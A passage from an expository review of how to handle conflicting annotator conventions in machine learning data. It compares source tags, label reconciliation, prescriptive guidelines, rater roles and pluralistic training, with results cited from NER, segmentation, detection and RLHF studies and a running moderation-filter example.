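and convert the score into a probability with the logistic function. In the training data, $t$ and $f$ are always equal. Any two weights that add up to 8 therefore give the same predictions, a 2% probability of "harmful" in chats and 98% on the forum. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and both end up at 4. When the company later applies A's tag to a forum post, the score is zero and the probability is 50%, which follows neither rule. An ordinary test would miss this, because its forum posts would all have B's tag.

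The problem is less serious when the sources overlap. In the earlier example, B labelled 80% of forum posts and 20% of chats. Among 1,000 quoted insults, about 67 forum posts would have A's tag and 133 chats would have B's, so the model would have some evidence that the tag matters and the platform doesn't.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much overlap a reward model needs. They used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels. Every pair of responses had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt. At 50%, the objective was independent of the prompt type, while at 100%, as in the original dataset, raters judged each type of prompt only by its matching objective.

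They trained three models on 30,000 comparisons at each level. The first received the objective as an extra input, in the form of a simple tag. The second had a separate output layer for each objective. The third added a discriminator to the separate layers, much as Chen and colleagues had done. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons where the objective did not match the prompt type.

| Training prompts that match the objective | Tag | Separate layers | Separate layers and discriminator |
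|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no overlap, all three models were only slightly better than guessing, and the more elaborate designs did not help. Accuracy on matching prompts still rose, from 60.9% to 64.1% for the model with the tag and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the one with the discriminator, so a developer who tested only on those prompts would think the models had improved.

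Having 10% of the training prompts not match was enough overlap for the model with the discriminator to reach 58.9%, more than half of the way from its worst result to its best. The company could get such overlap cheaply by having each pool label a random sample of the other pool's messages.

Two differences could explain why the tag did poorly here but well in word segmentation. In a reward model, anything the tag adds equally to both answers cancels out when their scores are compared, so the network has to learn how the objective changes the value of particular features. Separate output layers give each objective its own weights from the start. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also added the tag only after a frozen language model had processed the text, whereas in Ke and colleagues' segmentation model the tag passes through every layer with the sentence.

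The segmentation scores don't rule out confounding, though. Researchers test each tag on text from its own corpus, so a high score for the CTB tag doesn't show how well it works on *People's Daily* articles.

### Which tag to set for an unknown user

If the company has decided its own filter should follow A's rule, it can set A's tag on every message. The choice is harder if it sells the filter to other online communities, some of which want A's rule while others want B's.

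The company can start by running the model with each tag. The predictions will agree on 90% of messages, so the company needs to know the community's convention only for the other 10%, the quoted insults. Suppose 60% of communities want A's rule, and all communities have similar messages. Always using A's tag would then give the wrong answer on 40% of quoted insults, or 4% of all messages.

The company can also combine the predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues take a majority vote over all their rater outputs by default, so the result depends on which raters labeled the training data. The company could instead weight each pool's prediction by the share of communities that want its rule. This produces a forecast like the one from soft labels, but the company can change the weights later without retraining the model.

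Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019), in *Let's agree to disagree*, trained a network to classify small brain lesions on scans that six raters had labelled. The network had one output for each rater and a default output for their consensus, with a penalty if the consensus output differed from the average of the other six. Training only the rater outputs gave a poor estimate of the consensus and exaggerated the differences between raters. The test covered just two patients, but it suggests that a model needs explicit training for the case where nobody specifies a rater.

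Sudre and colleagues also noticed that two raters' labels looked inconsistent. Both raters said they had undergone clinical retraining, which may have changed how they labelled. A single tag for each rater cannot represent a change in that rater's convention, so a developer may need separate tags for labels from before and after the change.

The company could also try to infer the user's convention. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or using information such as their past interactions. For two known rules, a couple of well-chosen questions may be enough. Suppose a moderator from a new community follows that community's rule 90% of the time. Before any questions, the probability that the community follows B's rule is 40%. If the moderator marks one quoted insult as harmful, it rises to

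$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

and a second such answer raises it to 98%. The company should ask about messages on which the tags disagree, because the answers to other messages reveal almost nothing. Even 20 messages chosen at random would have a 12% chance of including no quoted insult at all.

This calculation assumes that every community follows one of the two rules. A community that allows quoted insults in reports to moderators but not in public threads would need its own tag, and enough labelled examples from both reports and threads to train it.

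## Making the labels consistent before training

A company that has already chosen a rule can make the labels follow it before training, so it doesn't need a model that learns both rules. Every model it later trains on those labels benefits. Reconciling the labels means finding where the sources conflict, deciding what each label should mean, changing the labels or the instructions to fit, and checking the result. A majority vote also leaves one label per message, but what that label means then depends on the mix of raters.

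### Finding the conflicts

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, organisation and location. The many public datasets for this task often use the same label for different things. In *Beyond Boundaries*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined 54 English and Chinese datasets into a collection called B2NERD and looked for conflicts in two ways.

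First, they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on others that had similar labels. For the label "location", two widely used datasets gave these results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | OntoNotes | 4.64% | 65.05% | 8.66% |
| OntoNotes | CoNLL | 64.52% | 1.20% | 2.35% |

In CoNLL, countries and states such as New Zealand and Minnesota are locations. OntoNotes labels them "geo-political entity" and keeps "location" for things like mountain ranges and bodies of water. A model trained on CoNLL therefore marks far too many locations in OntoNotes, which gives it low precision (the share of the model's locations that the test dataset also marks as locations). A model trained on OntoNotes misses nearly all the locations in CoNLL, so it has very low recall (the share of the test dataset's locations that the model finds).

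The same test on the company's data would give a less alarming result. A filter that had learned A's rule perfectly would have 100% precision and 75% recall on B's labels, and one that had learned B's rule perfectly would have 75% precision and 100% recall on A's. F1 would be 86% in both cases, which could be mistaken for ordinary error. The gap between precision and recall is more informative, because it suggests that one pool's definition of "harmful" includes everything in the other's. A low score can also result just from differences in the texts, for example if one dataset contains news and the other tweets.

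The second method avoids that problem by looking for the same name with different labels, such as "Belgium" marked as a location in one dataset and a geo-political entity in another. Yang and colleagues sorted these cases by whether a dataset gave the name another type, left it unlabeled or marked only part of it. The search takes little effort, but it only works for items that recur across datasets. Whole messages rarely recur the way country names do, so the company would need both pools of raters to label a shared sample.

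### Giving each meaning its own name

Yang and colleagues recruited four students with annotation experience to go through the conflicts and write a distinct name for each meaning. "Location" had covered different things, so the final list has separate entries for "location", "geo-political entity" and "location (w/o country)". Some datasets count phrases like "a hunter" or "he" as persons, so the students labeled these phrases "general mention of person". The final list has more than 400 types.

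The work took about 80 hours in total. Each student spent 3 hours in training, 12 hours on roughly 120 types and 5 hours in group discussions. It was quick because the students renamed each type for a whole dataset at once instead of relabeling any of the 1.4 million training samples. But renaming can't fix a dataset whose own raters followed different rules. The team left out Chinese datasets with low internal consistency.

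They then trained a language model on the renamed data and tested it on 14 datasets that it had not seen in training.

| Labels used in training | Average F1 on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Standardised names | 65.1 |
| Original names | 60.5 |
| Original names, plus the name of the dataset | 58.8 |

The standardised names helped more in English (7.4 points) than in Chinese (1.8). Some of the gain may come from clearer prompts at test time, since GPT-4, which the team did not train, scored 6.0 points lower with the test datasets' original names than with the standardised ones.

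The last row of the table is a form of source conditioning. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already used this method in *UniversalNER* to keep the conflicting definitions. They put the dataset's name in the prompt, so one model could count pronouns as persons for ACE but not for MultiNERD. The name helped most where datasets used the same label. Excluding rare types with erratic scores, the types that improved by more than 10% were "facility" (22.0%) and "time" (12.4%), which both have conflicting definitions. In MultiNERD, "time" means a well-defined period such as Christmas, while in OntoNotes it can also be "3 pm".

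A dataset name tells the model precisely which convention to follow when the user wants one from the training data. On 20 English datasets that were also in the training data, UniversalNER, which uses dataset names, averaged 84.8, and B2NERD's model, which uses descriptive labels, averaged 83.9. A new dataset has no name that the model learned in training, but the model can still interpret a label like "geo-political entity".

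Even good label names leave some conventions out. In one test dataset of restaurant searches, the correct label for "open right now" in "any restaurants open right now" is operating hours, and the model had no way to predict this. Yang and colleagues think there are too many such details to write down, but adding written guidelines to the prompt still raised the score of a version of the model trained only on Chinese data from 57.9 to 62.3.

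### When categories partly overlap

In image segmentation, a model assigns every pixel to a category. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pickup, which is labelled a truck in one dataset, a car in another and a van in a third. Pooling all the categories would give the model three correct answers for a pickup, but training would reward only the one used in the image's source dataset. The model would have to use some of its capacity to recognise which dataset each image came from.

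They build a shared list of categories that don't overlap, using three rules:

1. If two categories match exactly, merge them.
2. If one contains the other, split the larger one into the smaller one and the remainder.
3. If they partly overlap, replace them with three categories: the shared part and the two remainders.

For example, "truck" covers trucks and pickups in one dataset, and trucks and trailers in another. The shared list has "truck", "pickup" and "trailer", and each original label stands for two of them. Nobody has to relabel any images. If a dataset's label $c$ stands for the set of categories $m(c)$, the loss is

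$$L = -\ln \sum_{u \in m(c)} p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that the model gives to category $u$. A model that gives 0.5 to "truck" and 0.3 to "pickup" has a loss of $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ on the first dataset's "truck", however it divides the 0.8 between them.

This works well on the quoted insults. Let the shared categories be "abuse", "quoted insult" and "other". Pool A's "harmless" then means "quoted insult or other", and pool B's "harmful" means "abuse or quoted insult". Only "quoted insult" is consistent with both labels, so a model that can recognise such messages gets zero loss by putting them in that category, even though no rater used it. The company can decide afterwards whether to hide these messages. To train this way, it needs to know which pool supplied each label.

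Bevandić and colleagues tested the idea on street scenes. In half of the training images they merged cars, buses and trucks into one label, and in the other half they merged cars, bicycles and motorcycles. No image had a separate label for cars. They scored the models by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Their model scored 93.6% on cars, compared with 94.4% for a model trained on the original labels. Over all 19 categories it averaged 74.3%, compared with 67.6% for pooling the categories and 76.2% for the original labels. When the researchers combined real datasets, the gains over the simpler schemes were smaller, at most 1.5 points on the datasets used in training and at most 2.9 points on others.

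Relabelling by hand takes more work and can lose detail. *Training Semantic Segmentation on Heterogeneous Datasets* (Meletis and Dubbelman, 2023) puts the time needed to label every pixel in a street scene at about 90 minutes per image. An earlier project, MSeg, relabelled parts of seven datasets to fit one list of 194 categories and dropped 100 others to limit the work. Bevandić and colleagues compared identical models and found similar results on the 194 categories. When they included the dropped categories, the MSeg version scored much lower on some datasets, with 26.1% against 39.1% on one.

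But splitting categories can make the shared list too long. In one dataset a car window is part of the car, and in another it takes the label of whatever is visible through it. To represent both, the list would need categories such as "person seen through glass", which would nearly double its length. Bevandić and colleagues instead treated the two definitions of "car" as the same.

### Translating labels into one convention

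Often only one dataset's convention matters, and the other labels need to be translated into it. The easiest way is to use a table of equivalents. *TransPOS* (Li, Bankole-Hameed and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two collections of tweets that label parts of speech differently. Even the best possible table got only 88.3% of one collection's labels right, while a model trained on that collection alone, with no access to the other labels, got 94.3%. A table loses distinctions when the target scheme has fewer categories, and it can't reliably pick the right category when the scheme has more. In the company's case, a table that translates B's "harmful" as A's "harmful" is wrong for a quarter of those messages.

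Li and colleagues also built a model that used both the text and the other scheme's label. It scored 94.3% too, so the extra label didn't improve the score. They concluded that a model can't easily learn how two schemes correspond without some items labelled under both.

A later method had more success with the labelled boxes used in object detection. Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, give an example from driving datasets. A person on a bicycle gets two boxes in Cityscapes, one for the rider and one for the bicycle, but a single box in Waymo. Their method, Label-Aligned Transfer, works as follows:

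1. Train a separate detector on each dataset.
2. Have each detector label the images in all the other datasets, following its own convention.
3. Train a transfer model that sees an image's original boxes together with the detectors' boxes, and learns from their overlaps how the categories correspond.
4. Use it to relabel every dataset in the target's convention, and train an ordinary detector on the result.

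The measure is average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if it has the right category and its box overlaps the true box closely enough. As a detector accepts less confident detections, it finds more of the objects but usually makes more mistakes. AP averages the detector's precision over these levels of recall. The reported score, from 0 to 100, is the average AP across categories.

| Target dataset | Target data only | Labels from the target's detector | Label-Aligned Transfer |
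|---|---|---|---|
| *Datasets with different categories* | | | |
| Cityscapes | 55.2 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| nuImages | 39.2 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| Waymo | 44.6 | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| *Datasets of very different sizes* | | | |
| Cityscapes | 55.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| ACDC | 45.0 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| BDD100K | 57.2 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| SHIFT | 69.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

Kennerlev and colleagues summarise the gains as 4.2 points in the first setting and 4.8 in the second. Their detailed results show gains of 4.4 and 4.8 points for Cityscapes, and 8.4 for the small ACDC dataset. Much of this comes from having more images, since labelling them with the target's detector gives part of the gain. Using the original labels adds as much as 2.7 points more, perhaps because they locate small objects that the detector would miss. Results on the two largest datasets got slightly worse. With twice the training time, they were better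 than those of the target-only detectors, but those detectors had not been given the extra time.

The company could do this translation by hand. If each of 10,000 messages has one label from a random rater, pool B has labelled about 4,000 of them and called 1,600 harmful. Everything B calls harmless is also harmless by A's rule, so someone would only need to reread those 1,600 to find the 400 quoted insults.

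### Instructions that impose one rule

If the labels don't exist yet, it is better to prevent the conflict. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply one rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive ones, under which raters give their own views. In their Twitter experiment, the detailed guidelines that produced high agreement were prescriptive, and the question about what raters personally felt was descriptive.

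Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement is a fault to fix, because either a rater has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be what the researchers want to measure, and low agreement is weak evidence about the quality of the work.

Prescriptive guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. Labels made under prescriptive guidelines also don't record what the raters themselves believed, so nobody can later use them to find out how many people object to quoted insults. Descriptive data can answer that question, but only with dozens or hundreds of raters per item. One such study had 641 raters and covered only 15 items. An advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that the rules are written down, so people can challenge them.

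### Recording the clause instead of the class

Even with prescriptive guidelines, a label doesn't show which clause the rater applied. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) ask raters to record the clause and don't tell them what the classes are. A separate table then assigns each clause to a class. If the company's guidelines had a clause for messages that quote an insult in order to report it, switching from B's rule to A's would mean changing one line of the table.

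The researchers tried this with 200 sentences from news articles, 12 clauses and two classes, subjective and objective. One pair of raters recorded clauses and another pair chose classes directly. Recording clauses took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for choosing classes. The raters who recorded clauses chose different ones for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these both clauses led to the same class. Ordinary labels would have hidden those 66 disagreements, and a later change to the table could give some of those sentences conflicting classes. The raters who chose classes directly said they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on.

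The study had four raters, too few to show whether the method improves the labels. The method also helps only if someone thought of the distinction in advance. If the guidelines had a single clause for "insulting language", no one could later separate the quoted insults from the rest.

### Sending experts to the unclear entries

Most guidelines improve as raters run into hard cases, which is slow. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried to speed this up in a project that sorted tutors' remarks into 29 teaching moves or "none". Two experts had spent six months improving the project's codebook, the document that defines the labels. The researchers went back to the first version, had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks, and measured how far the models disagreed on each:

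$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$. The score is 0 if all six agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. They used these scores to choose which entries and remarks the experts should review. A language model then revised the codebook from the experts' input. They tested each version by having the six models apply it to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled.

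| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edit a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

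The models could find the unclear entries but couldn't settle them, and asking experts to correct a model's guesses barely helped. Having each expert label 60 disputed remarks and give reasons worked best. The comparison with six months of work makes the method look better than it is, because the experts had already done that work when they gave their reasons. When the rules later changed, the experts left most labels as they were, which may have lowered the score of their final version. He et al. studied only one project.

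The disagreement score can miss conflicts like the company's. If three models follow A's rule and three follow B's, $D$ is only $1/\log_2 6 \approx 0.39$, so a clean split between two rules ranks below a case where the models give many different labels. If all six models follow a convention that the experts reject, $D$ is zero.

### Written specifications from AI companies

For chatbots, the common rule can be a published document on how the model should behave. The best-known example, OpenAI's Model Spec, contains firm limits, defaults and criteria for grey areas, with worked examples. As *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains, each section has one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. When principles from different levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence. That ordering can't settle a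 conflict between two principles on the same level.

Such conflicts seem to be common. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports twelve leading models' responses to more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. The study found contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and rules too coarse to tell a good response from a poor one. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. Disagreement between models can therefore help locate gaps in the text, although the models also had different priorities. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict, the raters and the training algorithm have to decide between them, so each rater's own convention affects the training data again.

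More detailed rules can reduce disagreement considerably. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that a detailed document for each category cut disagreement between language models by a factor of up to 57 on real conversations. The models followed the text more closely than human raters, who tended to rely on intuition instead. Most of the remaining disagreements arose where more than one provision applied and the text didn't say what to assume about the user's intent. For example, one provision might ban insults while another protects people who report abuse, which leaves it unclear how to label a quoted insult.

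### Checking the result

Agreement between raters is the obvious check on a new rule, but kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly every item gets the same label. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether each chatbot response complied with the Model Spec. *SpecEval* attributes their low kappa to most responses being compliant. If two raters each marked 95% of responses as compliant and agreed on 94% of all responses, kappa would be only 0.37. Language models used as judges agreed with the human raters at least as well as those raters agreed with each other. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that the rule was right, since raters can share a misreading.

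A better check is to repeat the test that found the conflict. After the company has changed B's labels, a filter trained on them should do about as well on A's quoted insults as a filter trained on A's own labels. Someone who didn't make the changes should also label a random sample from scratch, including messages that were never in dispute, because a correction can change labels that were right. If the company had marked every message with quotation marks as harmless, it would have included "Everyone says it: 'you're an idiot'", which both pools call abuse. The company should keep the original labels and the record of who gave them so that it can undo the change.

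## Choosing between modelling a conflict and settling it

When raters follow conflicting conventions, a designer can settle the conflict by making every label follow one rule. The designer can instead model the conflict, either by predicting how raters will split or by learning each source's rule and choosing between the rules later. The better option depends on what the system is for, and answering four questions is enough to make most of the decision.

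### Four questions for the designer

Settling a conflict is easier to justify when a fact or an authority determines the label. A biopsy shows whether a suspected tumour was cancer, so a designer can train on the result and count a radiologist's departures from it as errors. A law, a contract or a platform's published policy can also determine the label. Without such a fact or authority, settling the conflict means choosing one group's convention over another's, and someone has to justify that choice.

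The choice between modelling a conflict and settling it depends partly on whether the system must give everyone the same answer. A chatbot can write short answers for one user and long ones for another without harming either. But a shared thread usually shows a message to all its members or hides it from all of them, and a benefits office has to treat similar applicants alike. Where the answer has to be the same, a model that has learned two rules can still apply only one, so modelling the conflict just postpones the decision. That may still be worthwhile if the policy is likely to change, because the company could then switch rules without relabelling anything.

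A model that has learned several rules also needs information about which one the user wants. A company that sells its filter to online communities can ask each community which rule to apply, but a chatbot's developer may have only the user's language or country. Such information can help. *PLURAL* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) built training data from an international survey of values. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged answers aligned with this data to be more representative of their national values. But a country's typical values may be a poor guide to which convention one person follows.

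Finally, the choice depends on whether there are enough labels. A model that learns each source's rule needs enough labels from every source, while one that predicts how raters split needs several raters per item. To measure how many, Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a language model on ChaosNLI with labels from 3 to 100 raters per item and compared each version with a model trained on majority labels. The table shows how much of the improvement from 100 raters each smaller number achieved.

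| Raters per item | Matching the split (KL divergence) | Telling disputed items from clear ones (correlation of entropies) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The pattern was similar on a chatbot safety dataset, where the figures with three raters were 90% and 62%. Kohli used all 100 raters' labels to decide when to stop training, so a team with only three per item might do somewhat worse. A conflict as regular as the one over quoted insults probably needs fewer raters.

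### What the raters are there to do

Whether an authority decides the label depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely explain why raters' judgments should count, and describes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide because they represent the population. Each role calls for a different way of handling disagreement.

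| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | people who judge as the designers would | designers' own labels, agreement between raters | one label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | people with relevant expertise | agreement between raters | one label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | a sample of the community, or people who know its views | neither of these checks | keep the share who chose each label |
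| Exercise authority | a random, representative sample | neither of these checks | depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

A company contradicts itself if it claims that its raters represent the public but dismisses raters who disagree with its designers. Coyne warns that such a company may seem to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with its raters while keeping nearly all the control.

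Vague instructions can also create a conflict. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were training InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, to follow their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Yet some of their instructions told raters only to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or personal opinion. Vague instructions may likewise have led pool A to answer "Does this message break the rules?" and pool B to answer "Would this message upset a reader?" If so, the company should ask both questions separately.

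Coyne recommends this kind of separation, with different raters and procedures for accuracy, offensiveness and style. It costs more, and the company still has to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward. The authority role is also hard to fill. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative sample and a developer that agrees to be bound by the result, and ordinary crowdwork offers neither.

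### Three cases

| | Tumour on a scan | Quoted insult | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or authority? | a fact, once the outcome is known | the platform's policy | neither |
| Same answer for everyone? | yes | yes, within a platform | no |
| Convention known in use? | not needed | yes, for each platform | often |
| Enough labels? | outcomes missing for some scans | yes, from both pools | few from each person |
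| Choice | settle | settle within a platform, model across platforms | model, with a default |

Suppose two radiologists label scans for cancer-detection software, one marking every faint shadow and the other marking only clear masses. Biopsies and later examinations show which patients had cancer, so the developer should train on those outcomes. Coyne similarly treats whether a chatbot is right about a medicine's dose as a factual question to be settled by evidence. The radiologists' labels are still useful where the outcome is unknown, and the known outcomes show how much to trust each radiologist.

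However, doctors mostly take biopsies of shadows that somebody found suspicious, so the outcome for other scans may be known only years later, or never. Outcomes also don't determine how high the risk of cancer should be before a radiologist recommends a biopsy. If one radiologist recommends a biopsy at a 2% risk and the other at 10%, they have different conventions about acceptable risk, and the hospital has to choose between them as a matter of policy.

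A platform has the authority to decide what it hides, so it should write down a rule for quoted insults and correct the labels to match, even though no later event will show whether a quoted insult was harmful. A supplier with many customers can instead train one filter with a tag for each rule, because each customer can say which rule it wants. Coyne's closest example is whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is offensive, which Coyne would answer with evidence about community standards. Even with such evidence, the platform would have to decide whether its members' objections justify hiding a victim's report that quotes an insult.

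A model can give different users answers of different lengths, and users can say which length they want. One length for everyone would make many users less satisfied without making anyone safer, and training on the average can favour a medium length that hardly anyone feels strongly about. The main difficulty is that each rater compares few answers and some have no stable preference. The company also needs a default for new users. Coyne would let the designers decide matters of style, because there is no right answer and the company has an interest in how its product sounds. Raters may still know more than the designers about what customers like.

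### Variation as a goal, and the case for one rule

Plank, who introduced the term "human label variation", takes a stronger position with Xu and Santosh in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). They argue that researchers first treated variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). If variation is only a signal, a developer can discard it whenever it doesn't improve the results. Xu and colleagues want to keep it even at extra cost, because language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, and the training data should represent the range of human values.

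They ask developers to recruit raters who reflect the target population, publish every rater's judgments, and collect ratings and written evaluations as well as comparisons. They admit that separating variation from error is still difficult. They argue that error is the smaller part, citing Zhang and colleagues' claim that it explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets. But Zhang and colleagues seem to have based that figure on mistakes in the chatbots' answers, not errors by raters.

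One argument for enforcing a single rule is predictability. People who use a platform need to know what it allows, and they can appeal a decision only if there is a rule to cite. A single rule also helps with safety. If a chatbot adapted to each user's idea of harm, someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could claim to belong to a group that sees nothing wrong with them. A single rule also makes responsibility clearer. Coyne notes that when designers defer to raters, there may be nobody to hold accountable for harm.

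Supporters of variation can accept fixed limits on dangerous requests but object to a single rule elsewhere, because even a perfectly predictable rule can disadvantage the same minority every time. Coyne also sees a risk of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide for everyone. Defenders of a single rule can answer that keeping the minority's labels doesn't protect anyone if the system never acts on them.

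Xu and colleagues accept that some systems have to reach one decision, and compare them to a court. The judges issue a binding ruling by majority vote and also record dissenting opinions, which later courts can consult. Similarly, the company could enforce A's rule while keeping B's labels and reasons, so the two positions are compatible for a filter. The dispute is harder to resolve for a chatbot that discusses politics, because even refusing to answer takes a position. Coyne would seek binding public input for such a chatbot, even on questions that have a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election.

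### Does keeping every rating make models safer?

Some researchers argue that preserving disagreement also improves safety. The main evidence comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers that an uncensored chatbot gave to gender-related prompts and rated each answer on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in total. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers. Raters differed by at least one point on the five-point scale on about 85% of the answers.

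Ali and colleagues estimated how ratings differed between groups, holding other characteristics constant. They report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but their percentages are differences in odds, meaning the chance of a higher rating divided by the chance of a lower one. The last column of the table converts each percentage into a probability, assuming the comparison group has a 50% chance of agreeing.

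| Group | Compared with | Quality | Change in odds | Chance of agreeing, if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | women | toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men | women | stereotyped | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | liberals | sensitive and open | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives | liberals | emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | sensitive and open | +58% | 61% |
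| Black participants | White participants | emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | aged 18–30 | helpful | −41% | 37% |

These differences are real, but people within each group also disagreed widely about toxicity. Their agreement was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. A company therefore couldn't tell from someone's gender or politics which convention that person follows.

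The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They handled disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the average change in score from before this training.

| Training labels | Number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
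| Average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | about 250 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal and that inclusive methods make models safer, but the training sets also differed in size. The full set had about three times as many labels as the majority set and more than 20 times as many as the unanimous one. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training pairs each method produced.

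The first-rater set allows a fairer comparison because it has as many labels as the majority set, and it preserves disagreement across the collection because each label is an individual judgment. It did slightly worse than majority vote, so the experiment gives no sign that individual ratings work better than majority labels when the number of labels is equal.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging did much better than majority vote with the same number of labels. This is probably because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. Majority vote then breaks the tie at random, keeping one rating and discarding the other two, which would explain why it did hardly better than using the first rater. Averaging uses all three ratings, but it also hides disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using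 all the ratings than for preserving the disagreement between them.

The training sets for different rating scales had a similar problem. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings, but the yes-or-no set left out every neutral rating.

Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently. Those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. These scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. A model trained on ratings from a group whose convention resembles GPT-4o-mini's would have an advantage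 in this scoring. Nobody asked the groups which model they preferred.

### How the test labels choose the winner

The same problem affects any comparison between modelling a conflict and settling it. Suppose a company that makes a children's game has adopted B's rule and wants to buy a filter. It tests three filters on quoted insults, comparing the results with the original five raters' labels and with its own policy.

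| Filter trained on | Probability of "harmful" | Calibration error against the majority label | Manhattan distance from the raters' split | Correct under the game's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1% | 1 point | 0.78 | 0% |
| Soft labels | 40% | 40 points | 0 | 0% |
| Labels corrected to B's rule | 99% | 99 points | 1.18 | 100% |

A different filter does best on each test. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is in its answers and how often they are right. The soft-label filter is 60% confident that a quoted insult is harmless, which exactly matches the share of raters who label it that way. But the majority label is always "harmless", so the filter is scored as underconfident.

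Kohli found the same reversal with real data. Models trained on majority labels had a lower calibration error against the majority label than models trained on soft labels (0.036 versus 0.098). Measured against all 100 raters, the models trained on soft labels did better, with a KL divergence of 0.136 versus 0.226. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 77.8% for soft labels and 76.9% for majority labels.

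Soft-label training directly minimises KL divergence, so judging methods by KL divergence favours it. Kohli therefore also trained on 80 raters' labels and tested on the other 20 raters' labels. This test measured the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the raters' labels, which none of the methods optimises. Soft labels still scored higher, 0.58 to 0.43, so their advantage at finding disputed items isn't just due to how they were tested.

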